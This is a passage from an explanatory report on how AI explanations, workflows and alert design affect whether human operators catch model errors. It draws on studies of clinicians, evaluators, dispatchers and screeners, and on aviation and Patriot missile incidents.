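| Biased AI | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

Heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to biased advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output, but not how they influenced it. To detect the age bias, a clinician would have had to notice that the marked areas were irrelevant to pneumonia and then work out what the model was responding to.

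Written rationales are easier to understand, but language models can write a plausible one for almost any conclusion. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested rationales in a competition run by MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. The 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, screened 48 entries about health equity. Some worked without AI, some saw only GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail an entry, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

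Evaluators with AI recommendations were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than those without. When GPT-4 applied objective criteria, adding a rationale made no significant difference. On subjective criteria, where evaluators could not easily check a rationale against the facts, they followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with one. Experts were just as susceptible as other evaluators.

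Accounts of the experiment differ on whether evaluators who saw rationales did better than unaided evaluators. Lane and colleagues' later paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that both groups with AI outperformed unaided evaluators, and that rationales increased compliance with the AI but not the quality of decisions. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version in which recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. In that version, evaluators who saw rationales rejected substantially more entries that an expert panel would have advanced.

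Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that evaluators agreed with GPT-4 about 75% of the time with or without rationales, compared with 54% for those who never saw its advice. The rationales mainly changed which recommendations people accepted, a problem that the overall agreement rate would not have revealed. However, the benchmark was the opinion of four experts, and nobody yet knows which entries would have succeeded.

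### Does transparency cause over-reliance?

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) investigates why explanations increase agreement. Its 200 participants judged whether 12 used cars were worth more than $15,000, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. About half also saw feature weights. The model was 98% accurate in tests, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that only half the answers participants saw were right. On average, the advice led participants to change 0.6 of their 12 answers from wrong to right and 1.0 from right to wrong.

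In a survey afterwards, participants rated how well they understood the AI's reasoning. Those who found it more transparent followed more of its right answers and more of its wrong ones, with almost equal associations (0.174 and 0.173). Matschak and colleagues split the association with wrong answers into two opposing parts. Perceived transparency was directly associated with following fewer wrong answers (−0.255). But it was also associated with greater trust in the AI's competence and a stronger feeling that the AI was responsible for the result, which together were associated with following more wrong answers (+0.428) and outweighed the benefit.

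This account is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, not the feelings, and people who had followed the AI may have rated it as more transparent afterwards to justify doing so. Seeing explanations correlated only weakly with spoiled answers (0.105), a correlation that could arise by chance among 200 people.

Explanations may also draw attention away from the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports an eye-tracking study in which planners with explanations spent more time looking at them and less at the shift plan they were supposed to judge. The planners liked the explanations, but the explanations did not significantly change how many recommendations they accepted.

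In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased the odds of a correct decision by about 16%. But participants corrected 37.7% of the wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without, so there was no sign that explanations helped them spot errors. In the same experiment, breaking the advice down by type of input, instead of giving one combined recommendation, measurably reduced how much wrong advice they corrected.

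### Making an answer cheap to check

An explanation gives people a reason to use it when it makes a difficult decision quick to check, just as a completed sudoku is much quicker to check than to solve. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier reading experiment in which checking the AI's summary and explanation was as hard as doing the task. People accepted the AI's answer instead of checking it.

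Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) varied how much effort it took to check an AI's advice in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Participants had to find the exit of a maze with the AI's help. In difficult mazes, they over-relied on the AI less when it showed its route in an easy-to-follow form, because they could quickly see if the route crossed a wall.

The difference between Cohen and colleagues' two tasks fits this account. An LSAT explanation refers to statements printed in the question, so a reader can check whether the conclusion follows from them. A description of a visual pattern is harder to use because the reader has to match each phrase to shapes in several panels. In an earlier experiment, Cohen and colleagues showed 27 people the AI's answer to each puzzle and then the explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after people saw the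 answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

The LSAT result is the best evidence here that an explanation can help people both follow right advice and correct wrong advice. Participants were also more accurate than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. But they still missed more than half of its errors, and each group was small. Explanations written by ChatGPT-5 helped more than those written by experts, so the wording or level of detail must matter as well as the task.

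Background knowledge can also make an explanation easier to check. DHInsights, a digital health publication, describes a 2026 experiment in which explanations from a language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses but brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. That could help a physician decide when to ask for a second opinion.

Operators sometimes need to know a model's reasons even if its prediction is accurate. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants made lending decisions with an AI that predicted defaults. They were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation when an explanation showed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the predictions and avoided the explanations. Chan also found that people undervalued explanations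 that would have complemented their private information and made their decisions more accurate.

In the pooled analysis of 2026, people gained more from AI that explained its output, but this is compatible with little or no improvement in judging advice. The analysis measured gain by comparing people with AI to people alone. If the AI is better than the person, an explanation that merely persuades people to agree will increase this gain, even if they correct fewer errors. The experiments with explanations may also have used different tasks or better models.

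### Recommendations as defaults

The form of the advice matters too. A recommendation to treat a patient conveys information about risk, but it also makes treatment the default. A doctor who goes against it and is wrong may face an audit or a complaint, or feel more regret. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this as an extra personal loss from mistakes made against the algorithm's advice.

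Consider again the patient whose risk rose from 4% to 17% after the doctor noticed a sign that the model lacked. A needless treatment cost 1 and a missed case 9, which put the threshold for treatment at 10%. Now suppose the model recommends no treatment, and a needless treatment given against its advice costs the doctor an additional 1. The threshold becomes:

(1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 9) = 18%

The doctor now leaves the patient untreated, despite having correct private information and using it correctly. Better calibration would not fix this, because the doctor already has the right probability.

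McLaughlin and Spiess suggest two remedies. A system can make a particular recommendation less often if operators are especially reluctant to override that recommendation, or give no recommendation when the model is unsure. An example adapted from their paper shows why the second may help. A person and a model each receive a different number, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the cautious choice is right if the two add up to at least 1. Mistakes in either direction are equally bad for society, but the person's penalty for a mistake made against advice is three times the penalty for any other mistake.

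| Advice | Wrong decisions without the extra cost | Wrong decisions with the extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always recommends one of the two options | 12.5% | 15.6% |
| Gives no recommendation when its number is in the middle third | 8.3% | 9.7% |

Allowing the model to output "don't know" reduces errors by 4.2 percentage points in the first column and 5.9 in the second. Part of the benefit comes from telling the person that the model's number is in the middle, and the rest from freeing them to use their own information without fear of blame.

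In practice, operators don't always defer more to firmer advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports that physicians chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions when an AI recommended one, compared with 42.9% when it only listed options to avoid. Always following the recommendation would have given the best treatment less than 32% of the time, so the physicians must have rejected a lot of poor advice. A specific proposal may have given them something definite to criticise. However, physicians did not do significantly better with any type of advice than they did without AI.

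### Highlighting relevant facts

A system can also help by pointing out the most important facts in a case without recommending a decision. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies this approach for people who don't have time to read a whole file. In hiring, for example, the algorithm could highlight a few lines of each CV and leave the manager to judge the applicant. The manager can verify each highlighted fact, whereas a summary written by a language model may contain invented ones.

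The choice of which facts to highlight can still mislead. If an algorithm highlights only what is unusual, a sophisticated reader infers that everything else is fairly ordinary, while a naive reader takes the highlighted facts at face value and fills in the rest with a best guess. Guo and Spiess prove that highlighting designed for sophisticated readers can work arbitrarily badly for naive ones, and they recommend designing for naive readers. Such a design can be simple, because highlighting surprising facts corrects the guesses that would otherwise be furthest from the truth.

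Guo and Spiess tested this in a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul. Highlighting up to ten facts chosen for each home cut the loss, their measure of error, by more than half compared with always showing the same facts. It also did better than showing all 43 facts other than the price, because some of the extra facts misled the simulated reader more than they helped. They did not test human readers, who might search the rest of the file less carefully once an algorithm has highlighted part of it.

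## Does it help to change when and how the advice reaches the operator?

A hospital can keep the same model and change the workflow, the order in which the doctor and the model work. The doctor might answer before seeing the model's advice, see advice only in some cases, get an alert only when the model finds a likely mistake, or start from the model's draft.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

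Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions of cognitive forcing (making operators think before they can accept advice) with 199 online participants. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time.

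In one version, participants answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they saw it only if they clicked a button. In the comparison conditions, participants worked without AI or saw a suggestion and explanation immediately. The three versions did not differ significantly from one another, so the table combines them.

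| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that participants corrected, but they would have done much better on those questions without AI. Their accuracy across all questions hardly changed. The figures imply that when the AI was right, participants' accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%, which offset most of the gain from correcting errors. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the same behaviour would have lowered overall accuracy from about 69% to 65%.

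Participants found the cognitive forcing designs more complex. Those who liked or trusted a design more also tended to correct fewer of the AI's errors, so user satisfaction is a poor guide for choosing a design. Buçinca and colleagues also measured how much participants enjoyed mental effort. Those who enjoyed it and those who didn't both became better at spotting the right ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong. But when the answer also had to include the best replacement, only those who enjoyed mental effort improved significantly, from 2% to 11%.

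The three versions take different amounts of time. A 30-second wait adds 50 minutes to a list of 100 cases. Answering first takes as long as an unaided decision, so it adds little time only if the operator would have examined the case fully anyway. Advice on request takes one click, but operators who need it may not ask.

### Why a first answer may not last

Later tests had mixed results. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two puzzles known for tempting people into a wrong answer. People without help got 33% right, and those who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 49% right. Those who could try each puzzle alone before consulting ChatGPT got 67% right, although only 38% of their first answers were correct. They also asked ChatGPT for help about twice as often as those who had access from the start. ChatGPT's answers were always right in this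 experiment, so the results show that a first attempt can make people seek out and use good advice, but not that it helps them reject bad advice.

In a 2022 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues with 19 veterinary radiologists, those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. The extra step did not slow them down overall. In the heart-sound experiment, doctors who answered first were no better at resisting wrong advice.

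People also give up good first answers after seeing advice. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) re-examined data from an experiment in which participants estimated the risk that defendants would violate the terms of their pretrial release. In 36% of cases, the participant's first estimate was more accurate than the algorithm's. In 32% of those cases, participants made their estimate less accurate after seeing the algorithm's.

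An operator who answers before seeing the advice can't be anchored by it while forming a view, and that view is recorded. But answering first provides no new evidence about whether the operator or the model is right, so an operator who trusts the model may still switch to its answer. To keep a correct answer, the operator needs a specific reason, such as a finding that the advice doesn't explain. Asking for that reason, or making the operator look at the evidence again after a disagreement, might help more than asking only for an answer.

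### Showing advice only where it should help

With selective advice, the operator decides every case but sees a recommendation only when it is likely to improve the decision. This differs from learning to defer, where the model decides some cases alone.

Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, point out that an operator may reject good advice, and that considering advice that contradicts one's own view takes effort. In simplified form, when the operator and the model disagree, it is worth showing the advice if:

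*a* × (*m* − *h*) > *c*

Here *a* is the chance that the operator will accept the advice, *m* is the chance that the model is right in this case, *h* is the chance that the operator is right, and *c* is the burden of considering the advice as a fraction of the harm from an error. Suppose *m* is 70%, *h* is 30% and *c* is 0.05. If the operator accepts the advice half the time, the expected gain is 0.20, which is more than *c*, so the system should show it. At an acceptance rate of 10%, the gain falls to 0.04 and no longer justifies the interruption. The researchers tested their method only on simulated people, and a real system would have to learn each operator's habits from past decisions.

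Noti and Chen tested a simpler version on 1,096 people, who each estimated the risk for 50 defendants. Participants gave an estimate first and could revise it if the algorithm's estimate appeared, except in the group that received no advice. A second model used the facts of the case and both estimates to decide whether to show the advice. It showed the advice in 37% of cases, and its decision to show or withhold it was right 74% of the time.

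| When participants saw the advice | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.281 |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.245 |
| Always | 0.230 |
| When the second model expected it to help | 0.219 |
| Only when the algorithm really was more accurate | 0.175 |
| Algorithm alone | about 0.20 |

Selective advice did better than constant advice even though participants saw much less of it. The last human group did better than the algorithm alone, but no real system could choose cases that well, because choosing them required knowing the outcomes. The standard was also low, since about a third of the defendants violated their terms and predicting a 30% risk for everyone would have produced an error of about 0.22, roughly the same as selective advice.

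The type of error changed too. If an estimate above 30% counts as high risk, participants with selective advice wrongly rated 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms as high risk, compared with 38% with constant advice. But they missed 51% of the defendants who violated their terms, compared with 42% with constant advice. A court that cared most about missed violations might prefer constant advice.

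People took more notice of advice when they saw it less often. Participants adopted the algorithm's exact estimate 31% of the time when they always saw it and 68% when they saw it only in random cases. Constant advice also made participants imitate the algorithm, which never gave a risk of 0%. They almost stopped giving that estimate themselves, although people working alone were unusually accurate when they gave it.

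Withholding some advice may make only some people more likely to accept later advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight financial decisions. For some participants, the AI withheld its advice on two of the first six decisions. On the last two, self-rated financial experts in this group accepted 53% of the advice, compared with 38% among self-rated experts who had received advice every time. Other participants accepted 68% if the AI had withheld advice earlier and 73% if it had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

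The self-rated experts also reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes withheld its advice, but the researchers estimate that this explains only about 2 points of the 15-point rise in their acceptance. The effect depended on how expert people thought they were rather than on their accuracy. The AI withheld advice at random and was always right, so the experiment can't show whether greater acceptance would be good with a model that makes mistakes.

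### Checking the operator's work in the background

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who thought that a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow box then appeared on her screen with advice to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

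The alert came from AI Consult, a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that Penda Health uses in its primary care clinics. Whenever a clinician finishes part of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, the tool checks the notes written so far. A green tick means it found no problem. The clinician can open or ignore a yellow notice, but must acknowledge a red pop-up before continuing. Even after a red pop-up, the clinician can leave the decision unchanged.

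Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* how Penda arrived at this design. An earlier version gave feedback only on request, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Penda then tried running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. The designers kept red alerts for missing vital signs but relaxed the standard for incomplete medical histories, because too many pop-ups would cause alert fatigue. They added the green tick after noticing that clinicians were waiting in case an alert appeared.

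The 2025 study covered 39,849 visits. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic, and independent physicians rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. However, the physicians judged only the notes, so better record-keeping may explain part of the gain. Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

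Clinicians did not heed the alerts much at first. They left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same share as in the other group, where the tool ran without showing its results. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda then appointed experienced users to coach their colleagues and told clinicians how they ranked. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other group. Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts, which suggests that they learned from the alerts.

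The colours tracked how often the physicians found treatment errors, which was in 68% of visits that ended with a red signal for treatment, 54% of those that ended with yellow and 34% of those that ended with green. A green tick is therefore weak reassurance, and a clinician who relied on it could make many errors of omission.

A later trial measured patient outcomes. In 2025, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, and they published the results in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, where failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm. The groups were spread unevenly across clinics. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the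 odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so a smaller benefit is still possible. Their estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Experts again gave higher ratings to the notes and recorded treatment plans in the group with the tool, but the tool did not significantly change how often clinicians used antibiotics correctly. Unlike the 2025 study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

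Agweyu and colleagues also asked experts to review 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. The experts judged 92% to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28% of cases. Under-reliance was therefore a bigger problem than over-reliance, at least in cases serious enough to trigger a red alert.

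Consultations with the tool tended to be slightly longer, but the median was 11 minutes in both groups. Running the model cost about four US cents per patient.

### Dividing the work

The model's output can also determine how much human attention each case gets. In Sweden's breast cancer screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial, with more than 105,000 women, compared this with a workflow in which AI first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images.

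| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for further tests | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Cancers found between screening rounds | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. Finding more cancers at screening isn't necessarily a benefit, since some might never have caused harm. The trial therefore also compared interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a negative screen and the next one. Results published in early 2026 showed slightly fewer of these with AI. The difference could be due to chance, but it met the trial's standard for showing that the new workflow was not meaningfully worse.

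The trial can't separate the effect of sorting cases from the effect of the marks on the images. It also counted readings instead of minutes, so the saving in working time may differ from 44%. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so this is a weaker test of what would happen if AI cleared low-risk cases alone.

In other workflows the model drafts a report and a specialist corrects it. The AI ECHO INSIGHT trial tested this on echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart). In *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time*, Buzby (2026) reports that the AI's interpretations were noninferior to human ones, meaning not worse by more than a set margin, and that AI assistance made reports more consistent. The reviewing cardiologists could not tell which drafts came from AI, so they couldn't have treated those drafts more leniently.

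In ordinary practice, reviewers will know that a draft comes from AI, and after hundreds of good drafts they may check less. A fall in reading time could then mean that the drafts are good or that reviewers are missing errors. A hospital can find out which by having a second specialist read a sample of the scans without seeing the drafts.

### Planting test cases

Airports can use threat image projection to check whether screeners are still paying attention when real threats are rare. The system inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system reveals that the threat was artificial and records a hit. If the screener clears the bag, the system reveals the miss. The screener then has to check the bag itself, because it could also contain a real threat.

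This gives supervisors a detection rate for each screener, which they could not get from real bombs. It also makes threats seem more common, and people search better when they expect to find something. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

A hospital could do something similar by occasionally showing a doctor advice the hospital knows is wrong, then revealing the error before anyone acts on it. If the model is wrong in 1% of cases, adding 20 planted errors to 1,000 cases would triple the number of errors the doctor sees and add about 2% to the doctor's work. Estimates of how often a doctor catches planted errors would be rough at first. If a doctor caught 80% of 50 planted errors, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points.

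Some evidence suggests that exposure to errors helps, but it comes from training rather than routine work. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, people who had seen an automated aid give wrong diagnoses during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. The experiments that planted errors in a chatbot's advice measured how many errors physicians missed, but did not test whether planting errors regularly would make them more alert. Doing so could also make operators reject more of the model's correct advice, and errors that staff invent may be easier to spot than the ones the model makes.

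### Which workflow suits which operator?

When operators are more accurate than the model, they should usually decide first and use the model as a check. Suppose the accuracies in the earlier example are reversed, so the doctor is right in 90% of cases and the model in 80%. They will disagree in 26 of every 100 cases, and the model will be right in only eight of those. Showing the doctor all 26 disagreements would waste time and could lead the doctor to change correct decisions. Showing only those where the model is most confident might catch five of the eight errors with five false alarms, which is a much better use of the doctor's attention.

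When the model is more accurate than the operators, having them answer every case first takes a lot of their time, and the model will be right in most disagreements. It makes more sense for operators to review the model's drafts, or to spend their time on high-risk cases and on facts the model lacks. Planted cases or independent second readings are most useful here, because operators will usually agree with the model whether or not they check carefully.

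Selective advice can help most when the operator is better at some cases and the model at others. It requires a record of how well operators do unaided on each type of case. An organisation can build this record by asking operators to answer a random sample of cases before they see the advice, then comparing their answers with the outcomes. A new version of the model changes which cases it handles better than the operator, so the system then needs new rules for when to show advice.

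## What happens when decisions are urgent and dangerous?

Emergencies are rare, so most alarms can be false even if the model is accurate. Suppose a model checks 10,000 patients, 1% of whom have a dangerous condition. It flags 90% of the patients who have the condition (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 95% of the others unflagged (its specificity). The model therefore flags 90 of the 100 patients with the condition, but also 495 of the 9,900 without it. Only 90 of its 585 alerts, or about 15%, are true.

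If *p* is the share of cases that are real emergencies, then:

share of alerts that are true = *p* × sensitivity / (*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity))

When the condition is rare, specificity matters much more than sensitivity. Perfect sensitivity would raise the share of true alerts from 15% to only 17%, while a specificity of 99% would raise it to 48%. A developer can increase specificity by raising the threshold for an alert, but the model will then miss more patients who need help.

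### How operators learn to dismiss alerts

An operator who dismissed every alert in this example would be right 85% of the time, and nearly one operator in five would get only false alerts in their first ten. Operators learn from this experience to ignore the model. Dismissing its alerts could still be a serious mistake, because the 15% chance that an alert is true is above the 10% threshold for treatment in the earlier example.

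Alert fatigue means that doctors respond less to a type of alert as they see more of it. The review *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* describes a study of two large academic medical centres where doctors overrode 83.3% of drug allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. Fatigue could explain the increase, but so could a growing number of irrelevant alerts.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of alerts that appear when doctors prescribe drugs electronically. Doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the alerts. At two Saudi hospitals, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 medicines ordered for inpatients, and staff overrode 95% of all alerts.

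Many of these overrides were justified. In the studies Poly and colleagues collected, expert reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. In one study, doctors overrode 77% of drug allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about prescribing for patients with kidney problems. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. That hospital could safely have removed many allergy alerts, which might have made doctors more attentive to the kidney alerts.

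### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

In Copenhagen, a model analysed the audio of emergency calls and estimated every second how likely it was that the patient's heart had stopped. Dispatchers who recognise a cardiac arrest can tell the caller how to give chest compressions until an ambulance arrives. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested whether the model's alerts helped dispatchers recognise cardiac arrests.

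The model processed 169,049 calls over 16 months, of which 0.7% involved a confirmed cardiac arrest. It detected 85.0% of the arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. But, much as in the example above, only 17.8% of its alerts were correct, while dispatchers were right in 55.8% of the calls they treated as arrests.

Whenever the model flagged a possible cardiac arrest, a computer randomised whether the dispatcher saw an alert. Among the confirmed arrests analysed, dispatchers recognised 93.1% (296 of 318) with the alert and 90.5% (304 of 336) without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups, even though the alert appeared about 20 seconds earlier.

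Random assignment makes this trial good evidence about the effect of showing an alert, but it was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Its results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 7. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial around a gain of 10 points, which turned out to be impossible because dispatchers already recognised more than 90% of these arrests without the alert. The same dispatchers handled calls with and without alerts, so what they learned from the alerts may have helped them in the other calls.

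If dispatchers had acted on every alert, including those the trial hid from them, they would have recognised 54 more arrests. They would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, a 2.7% increase and about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. That might be a good trade if ambulances were available, but the trial doesn't show how many of the 54 patients would have survived.

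Blomberg and colleagues regretted not giving dispatchers more training. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the tool also gave no reasons for its alerts. Seeing the phrase that triggered an alert might have helped dispatchers check the alert by asking the caller one more question.

### Prompt responses to sepsis alerts

TREWS, a sepsis warning system developed at Johns Hopkins, produced more encouraging results in a study of a different design. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarises the data on 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. After adjustment for other differences between the patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

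The study compared prompt responses with slow ones but did not assign clinicians to respond promptly. As Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* explains, patients whose alerts were answered late may have had an overwhelmed care team, which could harm them with or without an alert.

Suppose that the alerts have no effect, and that mortality is 12% on quiet shifts and 20% on busy ones. Each type of shift has 100 patients, and staff respond promptly to 80 alerts on the quiet shifts and 40 on the busy ones. Mortality will be 14.7% among patients with a prompt response and 18.0% among the others, which is also a difference of 3.3 points. The TREWS researchers adjusted for many such factors, so their result is better evidence than this raw comparison, but they could adjust only for what they had measured.

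The study also can't show what would have happened without TREWS. A randomised trial in Thailand did compare a machine-learning sepsis alert with ordinary care. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% in the ordinary-care group. This is stronger evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, but faster treatment doesn't prove that more patients survived.

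Other sepsis alerts have performed badly. In one evaluation, the widely used Epic Sepsis Model detected only 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one health system acknowledged just 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. The model did much worse when it could use only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, so many of its better predictions probably added nothing to what staff already knew. Sepsis alerts can be infrequent, since COMPOSER sent each nurse fewer than two a month on average.

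### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots were flying towards the same point near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tells one aircraft to climb and the other to descend. The timeline comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

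| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews about nearby traffic |
| 43 | The air traffic controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 33 | A copilot in the Tupolev points out the instruction to climb, and the pilot in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
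| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

Both aircraft descended, and all 71 people aboard died. The BFU believes that the Tupolev's crew would have followed TCAS if the controller hadn't spoken first. His second message seemed to confirm the decision to descend, but it added no independent evidence because it came from the same person. He didn't know that the Boeing's crew had received a TCAS instruction to descend.

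The Tupolev's crew could see the other aircraft, but it was dark and the two were closing at about 360 metres per second. The BFU concluded that neither crew could have avoided the collision by sight. The controller was working alone at two stations while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled a visual warning on his radar screen that would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision.

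The Tupolev's pilot in command had the authority to follow either instruction. The airline's manual prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS, but it also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. BFU listed such contradictory rules among the causes of the accident.

The CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* now explicitly requires pilots to respond immediately to an instruction from the collision-avoidance system, even if it conflicts with the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. A bulletin from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, warns that some crews may think they can disregard the system if they see the other aircraft, but they may be looking at the wrong one.

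This rule protects people because each aircraft's safe manoeuvre depends on what the other does. If one crew follows the system and the other doesn't, both aircraft may climb or both may descend. Learmount, writing for FlightGlobal, describes another such conflict, in which a controller told a Boeing 767 to climb immediately while the collision-avoidance system told an Airbus A319 to climb. The aircraft missed each other by 400 feet vertically and half a kilometre horizontally.

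### The Patriot shootings

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

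The crew had little independent evidence. They sent the electronic signal that prompts friendly aircraft to identify themselves and received no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power without the aircrew knowing. But the computer also used the lack of a reply as one criterion for classifying the target, so the crew's check repeated part of the computer's test and could not expose this error.

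Better evidence existed elsewhere, but the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring unit's radio because most of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Ministry of Defence inquiry considered it likely that a wider picture of the airspace would have helped the crew identify the Tornado. If the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

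The crew was authorised to fire in self-defence without asking headquarters. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and did not focus on identifying false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found the crew had followed existing procedures. Telling such a crew to use its judgement would have achieved little unless its training and information had also changed.

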